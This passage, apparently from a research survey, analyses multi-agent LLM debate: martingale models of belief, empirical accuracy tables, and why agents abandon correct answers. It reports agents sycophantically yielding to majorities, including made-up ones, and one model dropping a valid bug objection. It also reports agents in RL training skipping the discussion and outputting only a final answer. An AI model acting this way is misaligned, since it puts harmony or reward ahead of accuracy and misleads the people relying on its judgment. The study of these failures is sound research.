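Agents in real debates can agree more than this model predicts. Those of Du and colleagues often ended up giving the same answer. In the model, two agents who share a belief of 0.6 still give different answers 48% of the time, and in the five-agent example two agents differ at least 42% of the time on average, however many rounds they go through. In a cruder model, each agent in every round copies a randomly chosen answer from the previous round, and all five eventually agree. The expected share of right answers again never changes, so they agree on the right answer 60% of the time,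 and debate would lose everything that voting had gained.

The theorem is about one agent's belief and does not by itself determine what happens to a vote. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) credits Choi and colleagues with a proof that debate cannot beat a majority vote in expectation. That overstates the result, because the model itself contains counterexamples. If the five agents start with counts of 2 and 3, so that each is right only 40% of the time, a vote is right 31.7% of the time before the exchange and 33.3% after it. When the majority is usually wrong, a random shift in everyone's belief helps slightly more often than it hurts.

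### Which groups of agents meet the condition?

The third step of the proof requires an agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it observes. Identical agents who all observe one another meet this condition because they start with the same counts and add the same answers, so their beliefs never differ. Debate among copies of one model has this setup in its standard form.

Choi and colleagues list two further cases: separate groups of identical agents who observe only their own group, and an agent that sees only its own previous answer. The second case implies that revising alone, like debating, leaves the expected belief unchanged. That is hard to reconcile with the experiments of Bertalanic and Fortuna, where one language model almost doubled its score on hard word problems by revising alone. Choi and colleagues' model doesn't account for an agent that checks its own work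 and finds a mistake.

The condition can fail when agents observe only some of the others. Choi and colleagues' first counterexample is a line of three agents, each starting with counts of 1 and 1, where only the agent at one end answers correctly. After the exchange, the beliefs along the line, starting from that end, are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. The middle agent observes all three agents, and their average belief is 0.383, so its belief of 0.4 will tend to fall.

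The second counterexample is a ring of four agents, each observing itself and its two neighbors. If only agent 1 is right, the beliefs of agents 1, 2 and 4 move to 0.4, while the belief of agent 3, on the opposite side, falls to 0.2. Agent 3 now observes beliefs of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and its expected belief after the next exchange is 0.25.

The line and the ring break the strict martingale property, under which no past event makes a later rise or fall predictable, but they give identical agents no reason to expect a gain from debating. In the ring, agent 3 moves toward its neighbors, whether or not that is toward the truth. The expected beliefs of those neighbors, agents 2 and 4, fall from 0.4 to 0.375, and the average over the ring stays at 0.35. An agent's expected next belief is a weighted average of its own belief and those of the agents it observes. If everyone starts at 0.5, the forecast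 made before the debate for any agent in any round is therefore also 0.5.

For mixed groups, Choi and colleagues define the collective belief as the correct answer's share of all agents' combined counts. Suppose one agent has counts of 4 for the correct answer and 1 for the wrong one, and another has counts of 1 and 4. Their beliefs are 0.8 and 0.2, and the collective belief is 0.5. Each agent sees both agents' answers, and on average one of the two is right. The first agent's expected belief falls to 5/7, or 0.71, and the second's rises to 2/7, or 0.29. The weaker agent gains as much as the stronger one loses, so the expected collective belief remains 0.5.

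This balance requires all agents to observe one another and have the same total count. Suppose the better agent had counts of 80 and 20. The collective belief would start at 81/105, or 0.771, and be expected to fall to 83/109, or 0.761, after one exchange. The first agent's belief rests on 100 counts and the second's on five, yet each contributes one answer to the exchange. Differences between models therefore do not guarantee an improvement under these rules. The agents would also need a way to give more weight to the better answer.

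### Two meanings of "martingale"

The theory of rational belief also uses martingales, but for a different claim. Suppose a reasoner gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.6 and is about to see the result of a test that comes out positive 80% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 30% of the time if it is false. By Bayes' rule, a positive result raises the probability to 0.8 and a negative one lowers it to 0.3. The reasoner expects a positive result 60% of the time, so the expected new probability is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. A coherent reasoner cannot expect a test to raise its confidence on average, because a reasoner who expected that would already have reason to be more confident.

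Now suppose the hypothesis is true. A positive result then has a probability of 80%, and the expected new probability is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. If the hypothesis is false, the expected new probability is 0.45. The two cases average out to 0.6 only for someone who does not know whether the hypothesis is true.

Evidence cannot lower the expected belief in a true hypothesis if the reasoner is right about how likely each result is when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Let L be the probability of a result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its overall probability. Bayes' rule multiplies the reasoner's initial probability by L. If the hypothesis is true, each result is also L times as likely as it is overall, so the expected new probability is the initial one times the average of L², with results weighted by their overall probability. With those weights, the average of L is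 1. The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so the average of L² is at least 1. It is greater than 1 whenever the evidence is informative, and the expected belief then rises.

Experiments with an answer key track belief in the correct answer, which corresponds to the 0.70 in the example. If agents reasoned well and learned from one another, this belief would rise on average. If it stays the same, either the messages contained no information about the answer or the agents failed to use it, so the result does not show that they updated rationally. The other kind of martingale, from the reasoner's own point of view, can be used to test for rational updating without an answer key.

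The agents in Choi and colleagues' model use Bayes' rule to estimate how popular each answer is. An agent with a belief of 0.6 expects 60% of the answers it observes to be option 1. The theorem's condition ensures that this forecast is right on average, so the agent's expected belief stays the same after it sees the answers.

### When a reason counts only as a vote

In the treasure-chest problem, suppose four agents answer 560 and one answers 595, and all show their working. An agent in the model adds four to the count for 560 and one to the count for 595, whatever the working shows. A real agent could read the working, see that the four had wrongly subtracted 35, and switch to 595.

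The model also cannot represent an undercutting defeater, such as the discovery that Jones's report of rain was a guess. Counts in the model only grow, so further answers can outnumber a bad report but cannot cancel it, and ten reports copied from Jones count ten times. The theorem therefore shows only that exchanging conclusions is not enough to change the expected belief. It does not cover the discovery of defeaters, which is supposed to make debate useful on defeasible questions.

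Liu and colleagues make a similar criticism. They point out that a real agent also judges for itself what it has read, which they call private critique, and they add a term for it to the counts. The expected belief then rises or falls depending on whether the critique favors the right answer more or less than the agent already did. Choi and colleagues' neutral result is the special case in which the expected belief stays the same.

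In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) propose a rival theory with a more favorable conclusion, based on treating responses as evidence of varying strength. They assume that a hidden "concept", roughly a way of understanding the question, lies behind each response. An agent that reads several responses works out which concept best explains them all. Suppose one response is 20 times as likely under the right concept as under a particular wrong one, while four other responses are each twice as likely under the wrong one. Together, the four favor the wrong concept by 16 to 1, so the single response outweighs them, whereas in the counting model it would lose by four to one.

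Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, conclude that the two theories are compatible and describe different situations. One of Hu and colleagues' results is easy to reconcile with the urn. It states that the next round is more accurate when the previous answers include one that strongly fits the right concept. The same holds for the five agents above, whose belief falls to 0.3 when nobody is right and is at least 0.4 when somebody is. But this compares debates that happened to produce a good answer with debates that did not, and does not show that accuracy rises from one round to the next.

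In their other main result, Hu and colleagues show that debate can be more accurate than a vote on the opening answers. They assume, among other conditions, that at least one opening response fits the right concept better than any other, and that agents weigh responses as Bayes' rule requires. A language model that gives more weight to a fluent mistake than to a correct but clumsy solution would not satisfy the second assumption. Each theorem assumes how agents interpret one another's responses, so neither can establish which description fits a given model.

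The counting model needs a fixed list of answers, which open-ended questions don't provide. Choi and colleagues suggest creating one by grouping similar responses. They also tested debate on summaries of 30 news articles, scoring each summary by how many words it shared with a reference summary and reporting the best agent in each round. On one version of the score, the best single agent got 0.276, while debate got 0.269 after one round and 0.283 after three. On another, debate stayed slightly below the single agent's 0.187. These differences are very small, but the sample is also small, and word overlap is a crude measure of a summary's quality.

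*Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) argues that the theorem does not extend to creative writing. The possible responses are unlimited, and a judge scores each text on a continuous scale, so the next text does not come from adding up counts. The expected score could therefore rise or fall, and the lack of a theorem is not evidence that debate improves creative writing.

The same caution applies to a question such as whether it is ethical to genetically modify future generations. If the agents had to say yes or no, the counting model would still work and would predict no average change in how often they said yes. But a debate on such a question is meant to improve the agents' reasoning, and the model counts only their answers. An agent might drop a bad argument and add a condition about safety while still saying yes, which the model would count as no change.

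### Do agents' accuracies stay flat?

To test the theorem, Choi and colleagues recorded the five agents' average accuracy, before any vote, in each of five rounds of fully connected debate. The table shows these percentages for Qwen2.5-7B, alongside a single agent's accuracy from their main experiment.

| Task | Single agent | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 54.0 | 49.4 |
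| Word problems (GSM8K) | 87.1 | 77.4 | 72.9 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 49.4 | 40.5 |
| Sentence completion | 78.8 | 79.0 | 78.7 |
| Common sense | 81.5 | 82.3 | 83.4 |
| Human preferences | 47.7 | 46.1 | 45.6 |

From round 1 to round 5, accuracy on four of the seven tasks changes by about a percentage point or less. Arithmetic and word problems each lose about five points in round 2 and then level off. Formal logic falls in every round, from 49.4% to 44.9%, 42.5%, 41.6% and 40.5%. With 126 questions and five agents, that is about 56 fewer right answers out of 630. A fall that large and steady is unlikely to be due to chance. Llama3.1-8B also departs from neutrality, but upward, with its arithmetic accuracy rising from 63.4% in round 1 to 69.8% in round 2.

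The larger problem is what happened before round 1. Some researchers, including Zhu and colleagues, call the independent answers round 1, but Choi and colleagues call them round 0 in their description of the procedure, so their round 1 should follow the first exchange.

The arithmetic results support this reading. A vote on independent answers scored 99.0%. If those answers had been right only 54.0% of the time, a vote among five could have reached about 88% at most, even if no two wrong answers ever matched. The independent answers must have been right much more often than that, consistent with the single agent's 81.4%. So the first exchange appears to have lowered the average agent's accuracy by about 27 points in arithmetic and 10 in word problems. It made little difference on the other five tasks.

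The theorem predicts that belief stays at its pre-debate level, but this loss clearly violates that prediction on two of the seven tasks. A chart that begins at round 1 does not show this. Agents may have talked one another out of right answers, or the response limit of 512 tokens may have caused the loss. An agent that reached that limit while discussing its peers' calculations would have counted as wrong. Either way, the result strengthens the practical case for voting on these tasks and weakens the explanation that debate is neutral.

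Even if average accuracy stayed the same throughout a debate, that would be weak evidence for a martingale. Suppose every agent adopts the majority answer. On a two-option question where each of five agents is right 60% of the time, average accuracy would rise to 68.3%. On a question where each is right 40% of the time, it would fall to 31.7%. On a test with equal numbers of each kind, the average would stay at 50%, even though debate predictably changed accuracy on every question. A proper test would group the questions by the agents' initial belief and check whether average accuracy stays the same within each group.

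Choi and colleagues ran a more direct test on formal logic. Starting from the agents' answers at one point in the debate, they ran the next round five times and compared the average accuracy with the accuracy just before it. Across two models and three rounds, the change ranged from a fall of 0.5 points to a rise of 2.3, with accuracy rising in five of the six cases. This fits the claim that debate leaves the expected belief roughly unchanged, but the figures are still averages over all the questions. The test also used sparse debate, to which the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

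Most results for stronger models measure the group's answer, not the average agent's. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.4% on the MMLU exam with a simple vote and 93.8% after five rounds of debate. On GSM8K, both methods scored 99.0%. Debate had almost no room to improve accuracy on either test because the voting scores were already so high.

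The clearest evidence against neutrality comes from a much larger set of debates that meet the theorem's conditions. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) had three copies of the same model debate questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for three rounds. Every agent saw all the current answers. Over 6,925 debates with 14 models or model versions, debate changed the opening majority's answer from wrong to right 804 times and from right to wrong 251 times, a net gain of 553 right answers, or about eight percentage points.

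Part of that gain may come from how Li and colleagues counted votes. When three agents gave three different answers, the researchers took the alphabetically first answer as the majority, and such ties decided about 10% of the majorities in the portion of the data they checked. A debate that starts with such a tie and ends in agreement on the right answer can count as a correction even though there was no wrong majority to correct. The figures also measure the majority's accuracy, which can rise while the average agent's stays the same. Still, an eight-point gain is far larger than the shift of a point or two in the urn examples.

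The balance also differs from model to model. In a separate run by Li and colleagues, three copies of GLM-4.6 answered 200 questions, and the majority's accuracy went from 76.0% before debate to 75.5% after. Debate turned six right majorities wrong and five wrong ones right. These agents were close to neutral mainly because debate seldom changed whether the majority was right, whereas in the urn example almost 30% of majorities change between right and wrong.

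## Why do agents abandon correct answers during debate?

A debate can leave a group's accuracy unchanged because hardly any agents change their answers, or because *corrections* (changes from a wrong answer to the right one) and *subversions* (changes from the right answer to a wrong one) cancel out. Researchers have counted both kinds of change and looked for their causes by hiding parts of the debate from the agents. Agents tend to follow the majority they see, even when the experimenter has made it up. They also abandon many right answers when nobody contradicts them.

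### Changes that cancel out

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro. When the copies disagreed, each answered again under several separate conditions, including one where it reconsidered alone and another where it read the others' answers and reasoning. The majority vote was right on 77.35% of the questions in both of these conditions, though not exactly the same ones.

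| Majority vote | Right after debate | Wrong after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right after reconsidering alone | 3,683 | 107 |
| Wrong after reconsidering alone | 107 | 1,003 |

Debate gained 107 right answers and lost 107 others compared with reconsidering alone. Some of these differences would have appeared anyway, because GPT-4o does not always give the same answer twice.

Equal counts do not mean equal rates. As *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) points out, a group with many right answers has more chances of subversion and fewer of correction. Here, 107 is 9.6% of the wrong votes but only 2.8% of the right ones. In general, suppose that a share p of answers starts out right, and that debate subverts a share s of those and corrects a share c of the rest. Accuracy then changes by

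(1 − p)c − ps.

Debate leaves accuracy unchanged when c/s equals p/(1 − p), where p is accuracy before debate, c is the share of wrong answers that agents correct, and s is the share of right answers that they abandon. At 77% accuracy, the correction rate must therefore be about 3.4 times the abandonment rate to keep accuracy from falling, and at 90% it must be nine times as high. Accurate agents can thus become less accurate through debate even if they are fairly good at recognizing a right answer.

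*HCP-MAD* (2026) reports that standard debate on the MMLU exam corrected a third of the wrong responses but made 18% of the right ones wrong. Because almost 82% of the responses started out right, accuracy fell by nearly nine points.

### When weaker agents join stronger ones

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Alone, these models scored 82.6%, 55.6% and 34.0% on MMLU. Each group debated for two rounds on samples of 100 questions, and the researchers repeated this five times per task. The table compares a vote on the opening answers with a vote after debate, in percent.

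| Group | Common sense | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |

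Replacing one of three Llama agents with the weaker Mistral roughly doubled the accuracy lost in debate. Including one Mistral with two GPT agents did less harm, and a group of two Llama agents and one GPT agent improved after debate on two of the three tasks. Accuracy fell after debate in all ten groups on the common-sense task, in seven on MMLU and in four on GSM8K. Many of these changes are within the margins of error, but the consistent drop on common sense is hard to attribute to chance.

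Wynn and colleagues also tracked individual answers. Most agents that started wrong stayed wrong, and more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The fewer peers shared an agent's right answer, the more likely the agent was to drop it. This looks like social pressure, but question difficulty could also explain it. When no peer shares a right answer, the question is probably hard, and the agent may have been guessing and would have wavered anyway.

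*SLMJury* (2026) reports a similar effect in small models acting as judges. Qwen3-4B alone was right 87.8% of the time, but a debate between it and two weaker models was right only 84.5% of the time. When three copies of Qwen3-4B debated, an agent with the correct answer abandoned it in 35–40% of the cases that began with disagreement.

### What happens to a correct minority?

Debate did far better on the logic puzzles in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025). The puzzles involve knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. In one puzzle, exactly one of the four players is a spy. Rachel says that she and Violet have the same role, Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth, Olivia says that exactly one of those two is telling the truth, and Peter makes a more complicated claim. Rachel and Violet turn out to be knights, so Olivia's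 statement is false. She is a knave and Peter is the spy.

The agents first assigned a role to every player. They then discussed the players one at a time, and each agent could revise its view after each discussion. The share of puzzles that the average agent solved completely rose from 35.3% to 77.1% with four players and from 22.7% to 44.9% with eight. These gains are much too large for the neutral-drift model to explain. However, the procedure also made agents work through each puzzle step by step, and Wu and colleagues did not test agents that worked step by step without discussion, so we don't know how much of the gain came from discussion.

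Researchers varied six factors in a debate experiment: the number of agents, the mix of models, whether agents saw one another's stated confidence, the order of discussion, the number of passes through the players and the size of the puzzle. The strength of the models mattered most, and mixing strong models helped modestly. Larger puzzles lowered accuracy. Order, visible confidence and a second pass had no statistically significant effect. Larger teams did better, but the researchers enlarged the team by adding the strongest agent, so the improvement may also be due to that agent's strength. Teams that began without a clear majority ended up more accurate, other things being equal.

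Agents in a majority usually kept their answer. When they started in a correct majority on a player's role, they ended up right more than 97% of the time. When they started in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up right in 34.4% of cases, GPT-5-mini in 30.0% and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 3.6%. These rates probably understate how often a correct minority could persuade the majority, because some wrong majorities had no correct teammate. Overturning a wrong majority was rare, but it was the kind of change most strongly associated with solving the puzzle.

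Hao and colleagues measured the effect of numbers more directly by constructing the answers of four peers and varying how many were right. GPT-4o's accuracy was 5.6% when all four peers were wrong, 14.0% when one was right, 61.2% when two were right and 89.2% when three were right. The biggest increase came with the second right peer, which made right and wrong answers equal in number.

### Why repetition can outweigh a better answer

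*Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) presents an earlier theory that predicts this pull toward the majority. It assumes, as Hu and colleagues do, that an agent infers a hidden concept from the responses it reads. The agent first weights each concept using the question alone, then multiplies that weight by the probability of each peer's response under that concept.

Suppose the question alone makes the agent favor the right concept by 9 to 1, and each wrong response is twice as likely under the wrong concept. After three wrong responses, the odds are 9 to 8, still in favor of the right concept. After four, they are 9 to 16, and the agent favors the wrong one. The agent counts the question once but counts every repetition of the error as separate evidence, even though copies of one model may all be repeating the same mistake.

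Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar responses grows, their shared concept alone determines the agent's next answer. This result concerns very large groups, so it does not establish how five agents behave. They also define a misconception as a wrong concept that, by the model's estimate, explains most questions of some type better than the right one does. The more agents share a misconception, the lower the expected accuracy of the debate.

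In one experiment, an agent read 11 responses, some of which supported an answer that the researchers had picked at random. The more responses supported that answer, the more likely the agent was to give it. Because the answer was picked at random, a tendency for majorities to be right cannot explain this effect. But each additional response also added an argument, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the number of responses from the effect of their content.

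### Agreement for its own sake

Agents may also give way because they are sycophantic. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) define sycophancy between agents as putting harmony ahead of the task. They studied debates that began with a disagreement in which at least one agent was right. In common-sense debates between two agents, using Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B or one of each, 80–86% of these disagreements did not end with both agents right. That figure includes debates in which the agents went on disagreeing, so the right agent gave in less often than this.

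To measure sycophancy, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini read the debates and score how much each agent echoed the others without reasoning independently. This score correlated at 0.902 with how often agents abandoned right answers across the common-sense experiments. The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scoring instructions told GPT-5-mini to look for agents that had changed their responses to match others. An agent that abandons a right answer for a peer's wrong one will therefore tend to score high on both measures.

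Their second experiment tested cause and effect better, by instructing agents to behave at one of eight levels of agreeableness, from a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that seeks harmony. Telling agents to be agreeable lowered accuracy somewhat, but telling them to be less agreeable barely raised it. Two Qwen agents scored 83.6% on common sense without such instructions, 82.0% with the worst combination of levels and 83.9% with the best. On MMLU-Pro, the gap between the best and worst combinations reached 5.9 points for one mixed pair.

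Wynn and colleagues got a similar result when they promised agents a payoff for each correct answer. Subversions did not become noticeably rarer, and in many cases they increased. Wynn and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback has made the models compliant. If so, a line in the prompt may be too weak to counteract that training, and these experiments cannot rule out sycophancy as a major cause.

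### Telling the causes apart

An agent might abandon a correct answer because more of its peers favor another one, because a peer's argument is persuasively worded, or because it shares an error with the others from training. To separate these causes, researchers need to know how often the agent would have changed its answer without any peers.

Hao and colleagues measured this on the questions where their five copies of GPT-4o had disagreed. The agents answered under three conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing only the others' answers, and reading the others' full responses. The table counts agents that changed their answer when they reconsidered alone, those that changed only once they saw a peer's answer, and those that changed only once they also read the reasoning.

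| What changed the answer | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Peers' answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Peers' reasoning | 166 | 146 | 175 |

About half of the changes from right to wrong would have happened without peers. Simply counting such changes after a debate, as Wynn and colleagues did, therefore probably overstates how many were caused by debate. On similar questions, the rate of change without peers ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus.

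Reading their peers' reasoning made agents more willing to change their answers but no better at choosing when to do so. Hao and colleagues compared initially wrong agents that had at least one right peer with initially right agents, adjusting for how many peers supported each agent's opening answer. When agents saw only answers, 33.1% of the wrong agents switched to the right answer and 24.4% of the right agents switched to a wrong one. With full reasoning, the figures were 40.4% and 32.1%. Agents could tell right from wrong to some extent, but the gap between the two rates did not widen, as it should have if they had mainly responded to the quality of the arguments.

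Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, ran a similar comparison with models from seven companies, which judged whether computer programs were correct. The seven agents were unanimous on 43.2% of 280 programs at first, and on 83.6% after a second look without peers. Unanimity rose to 89.6% when they saw the others' verdicts and to 93.9% when they also read the others' reasoning. The excerpts of reasoning were at most 400 characters long, so this was a weak test of what a full argument can do.

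Shu also showed the models random verdicts with stock justifications. When the models then changed their own verdicts, they moved toward the made-up majority almost 90% of the time. Part of this may be coincidence, since 82% of the random verdicts were "correct", which was also the models' usual verdict. In a real debate, one model found a bug but then dropped its objection, explaining that "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation."

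These experiments give good evidence that agents follow the majority. The evidence that persuasive wording sways them is weaker, because adding reasoning to an answer also adds length and information. A better test would keep the argument the same and change only its style.

Unlike both of these, shared error exists before any exchange. Shu's models became much more alike after reconsidering their answers without contact, which suggests that they had similar leanings to begin with. In the study by Hao and colleagues, 49% of the agents that started wrong and kept their answers when reconsidering alone had no peer with a right answer to copy, however carefully they read the others' responses.

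### What could be noticed without an answer key?

Following the majority is the easiest of the three causes to detect. Suppose an agent is considering whether it is ethical to genetically modify future generations. Researchers can give it the same arguments twice, telling it once that four of its five peers approve and once that four oppose. If its position regularly follows the tally, researchers can conclude that the tally is influencing it, even if they don't know the right answer. The agent may still be reasonable, because agreement among competent, independent peers is some evidence on a factual question, and the agent has no way of knowing that the tally is false.

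Yielding to wording can be detected in a similar way. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) tracks whether agents changed their positions in debates on 50 open-ended opinion questions, where each turn had a friendly, neutral or hostile tone. If a position depends on tone when the argument is otherwise the same, the wording has had an undue effect. It is harder to assess an agent that changes its mind after reading a new argument, because someone has to judge whether the argument contained a real defeater, such as evidence that a technique is unsafe, or only sounded convincing. The agent's own explanation helps, but it may not give the actual cause.

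Errors that all the agents share are the hardest to notice without an answer key. Comparing their answers with those of people or differently trained models might reveal disagreement, but not which side is wrong. Debate can also strengthen a shared bias. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* predicts that a group will settle on a collective bias once conformity passes a threshold. That threshold depends on the models' initial bias and how random their responses are.

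Disagreement among the opening answers is a useful warning of error, but debate tends to remove it. On the 291 programs for which Shu had usable verdicts throughout, the majority was wrong 24 times before debate, and at least one model dissented in 16 of those cases. After three rounds, the majority was wrong 22 times, and all 22 verdicts were unanimous. Researchers could identify these errors by running the programs. Contested questions have no such check, so researchers would see only the agreement unless they had kept the opening answers.

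## Which changes to debate move beliefs toward the right answer?

In the counting model of Choi and colleagues, an agent's expected belief stays the same during debate because right and wrong answers each add one to a count. It moves toward the right answer only if right answers influence other agents more than wrong ones do. Researchers have tried to give right answers more influence by protecting good answers, having agents report their confidence, training them to criticize, and pairing different models. These methods usually beat ordinary debate, but their advantage over a majority vote is smaller and less certain.

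### A one-line change to the model

Take again the five agents who start with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one. If k of their five answers are right, the ordinary update gives every agent a new belief of (3 + k)/10, which averages 0.6. Now let each wrong answer add only half a count. The new belief becomes

(3 + k) / [3 + k + 2 + ½(5 − k)].

With three right answers, this gives 6/9, or 0.67, compared with 0.6 under the ordinary update. Averaged over all values of k, the expected belief rises from 0.60 to 0.66. If right answers add half a count and wrong ones a full count, it falls to 0.54. If every answer adds half a count, it stays at 0.60, so the expected belief changes only when right and wrong answers add different amounts.

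The harder problem is deciding which answers deserve less weight when nobody knows which are wrong.

### Locking in answers

Choi and colleagues first tried an "oracle" version of debate that uses the answer key. Once an agent gives the right answer, it keeps that answer for the rest of the debate. They also tested two rules that use the majority answer in place of the key. Under the Conformist rule, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the majority in the previous round. Under the Follower rule, an agent adopts the majority answer from the previous round with 30% probability and otherwise answers afresh.

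The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in percent after five rounds in which every agent observed all the others.

| Method | Arithmetic | Word problems | Other five tasks | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 67.0 | 83.3 | 69.1 | 70.8 |
| Conformist | 89.0 | 91.3 | 69.3 | 75.2 |
| Follower | 90.0 | 91.3 | 69.8 | 75.8 |
| Oracle | 94.0 | 96.7 | 77.9 | 82.9 |
| Vote without debate | 99.0 | 94.0 | 69.1 | 76.9 |

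Nearly all the improvement from the two practical rules comes from the mathematical tasks, where ordinary debate did the most damage. The rules mainly stop agents from abandoning answers that a vote would have chosen. Neither rule matched the vote's average in any of the six set-ups that Choi and colleagues tried.

Choi and colleagues present the oracle as an upper bound on what a bias toward right answers could achieve. The bound is generous because repeated guessing also raises the score. An agent that guessed at random on a two-option question and stopped at its first right answer would be right 98% of the time after six attempts. On pairs of chatbot replies, which also offer two options, the oracle version scored 59.7%. This suggests that agents who started wrong seldom changed their answers.

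The oracle still did worse than the vote in arithmetic, even though it never loses a right answer. To see how this can happen, suppose two agents are right and the other three each give a different wrong answer. The right answer wins the vote, with two votes to one for each of the others. If the three mistaken agents then settle on the same wrong answer, that answer wins by three to two, although neither of the correct agents has changed its mind.

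The Conformist and Follower rules tend to move agents toward the majority's answer, which brings them closer to the truth only when the majority is more accurate than its individual members. In the earlier two-option example, each of five agents is right 60% of the time and the majority is right 68.3% of the time. The Follower rule then raises an agent's accuracy to 62.5%, if fresh answers are as accurate as before. When each agent is right only 40% of the time, the rule lowers accuracy to 37.5%.

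### Starting with more varied answers

A debate is unlikely to reach the right answer if no model starts with it. Zhu and colleagues therefore sample ten answers and start the debate from five of them, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time, sampling ten answers instead of five raises the chance that at least one is right from 67% to 89%. Choosing five different answers is meant to keep the right one in the debate.

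As intended, this raised the share of debates that began with at least one right answer from 79.2% to 91.0% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 74.2% to 90.3% with Llama-3.1-8B.

Zhu and colleagues prove that diversity improves the final result if the chance of success never falls as the number of distinct opening answers grows. That assumption is doubtful when the right answer is already common. Suppose seven of ten samples are right and the other three give different wrong answers. Selecting five samples for diversity keeps all three wrong answers and only two right ones, so the share of right answers falls from 70% to 40%, and agents that only count answers become less accurate. Diversity helps on such a question only if agents can recognize the right answer, which the counting model rules out.

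The results suggest that they often cannot. Many more debates contained a right answer, but accuracy on all of MMLU was 74.3% for Qwen, compared with 76.4% for a majority vote, and 68.7% for Llama, compared with 71.1%. Diverse starts beat the vote on several smaller tests, including common-sense questions with Qwen (83.6% against 80.8%) and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, with Llama (32.1% against 29.0%). This fits the idea that variety is most useful when the right answer is rare. The method also had ten samples to choose from, while the vote apparently used five, so a vote among ten would have been a fairer comparison.

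### Weighting answers by confidence

Zhu and colleagues' other method has agents state their confidence along with their answers. In their version of the counting model, an agent adds a peer's confidence to the count for that peer's answer, where it previously added one:

new count = old count + total confidence of the agents who chose that answer.

If agents are more confident when they are right, weighting answers by confidence has the same effect as giving wrong answers half a count. Zhu and colleagues conclude that expected belief in the right answer must then rise. Their proof treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages, so the theorem can fail. Suppose two agents start with counts of 1 and 1. Their confidence is always 0.5 when they are wrong, and either 1 or 0.1, with equal chances, when they are right. Average confidence is higher for right answers (0.55), yet the expected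 belief falls from 0.500 to 0.498. The drop is tiny, and it cannot happen if confidence takes one value for right answers and a lower one for wrong answers.

A more practical problem is that confidence has to be higher for right answers than for wrong answers to the same question. Suppose an agent is right on 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, and always reports those figures as its confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its right and wrong answers to any one question get equal weight, so expected belief does not move.

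Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, to make agents' stated confidence informative. If w is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is proportional to log w for a right answer and log(1 − w) for a wrong one. An agent with a 70% chance of being right therefore maximizes its expected reward by stating 0.7. Before scaling, that expected reward is −0.61, compared with −0.93 for stating 0.95. A second stage of training rewarded agents for reaching the right answer after reading their peers' answers and confidence.

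During this training, the agents learned to skip the discussion and output only a final answer, so the researchers rewarded phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical". Such phrases in the trained agents' debates are therefore poor evidence that one agent has persuaded another.

The trained agents beat a majority vote in 15 of 16 comparisons, usually by less than two points. On MMLU, Qwen scored 76.9% against 76.4% for the vote, and Llama scored 72.0% against 71.1%. The lead was larger on GPQA with Llama, at 35.2% against 29.0%, even though the training had not included GPQA questions. But the vote came from the untrained models, so part of the gain may come from the extra training. Zhu and colleagues also trained agents to combine answers without the confidence reward. When both versions had diverse starts, the reward raised MMLU accuracy by 1.7 points for Qwen and 1.3 for Llama.

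In one of their sample debates, an agent switched to the right answer even though the confidence scores favored wrong ones. The question asked for the phase of a moon that sets at noon, which is the third quarter. On a scale from 0 to 10, two agents chose a waning crescent with confidence 2 and 3, two chose a full moon with confidence 3 each, and one chose the third quarter with confidence 2. Weighting the votes by confidence therefore lowered the right answer's share from 20% to about 15%. One of the agents that had chosen a full moon then switched to the third quarter, citing the other agent's reasoning, and reported a confidence of 8. Its explanation was muddled and still accepted part of the argument for a full moon.

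### Training agents to criticize

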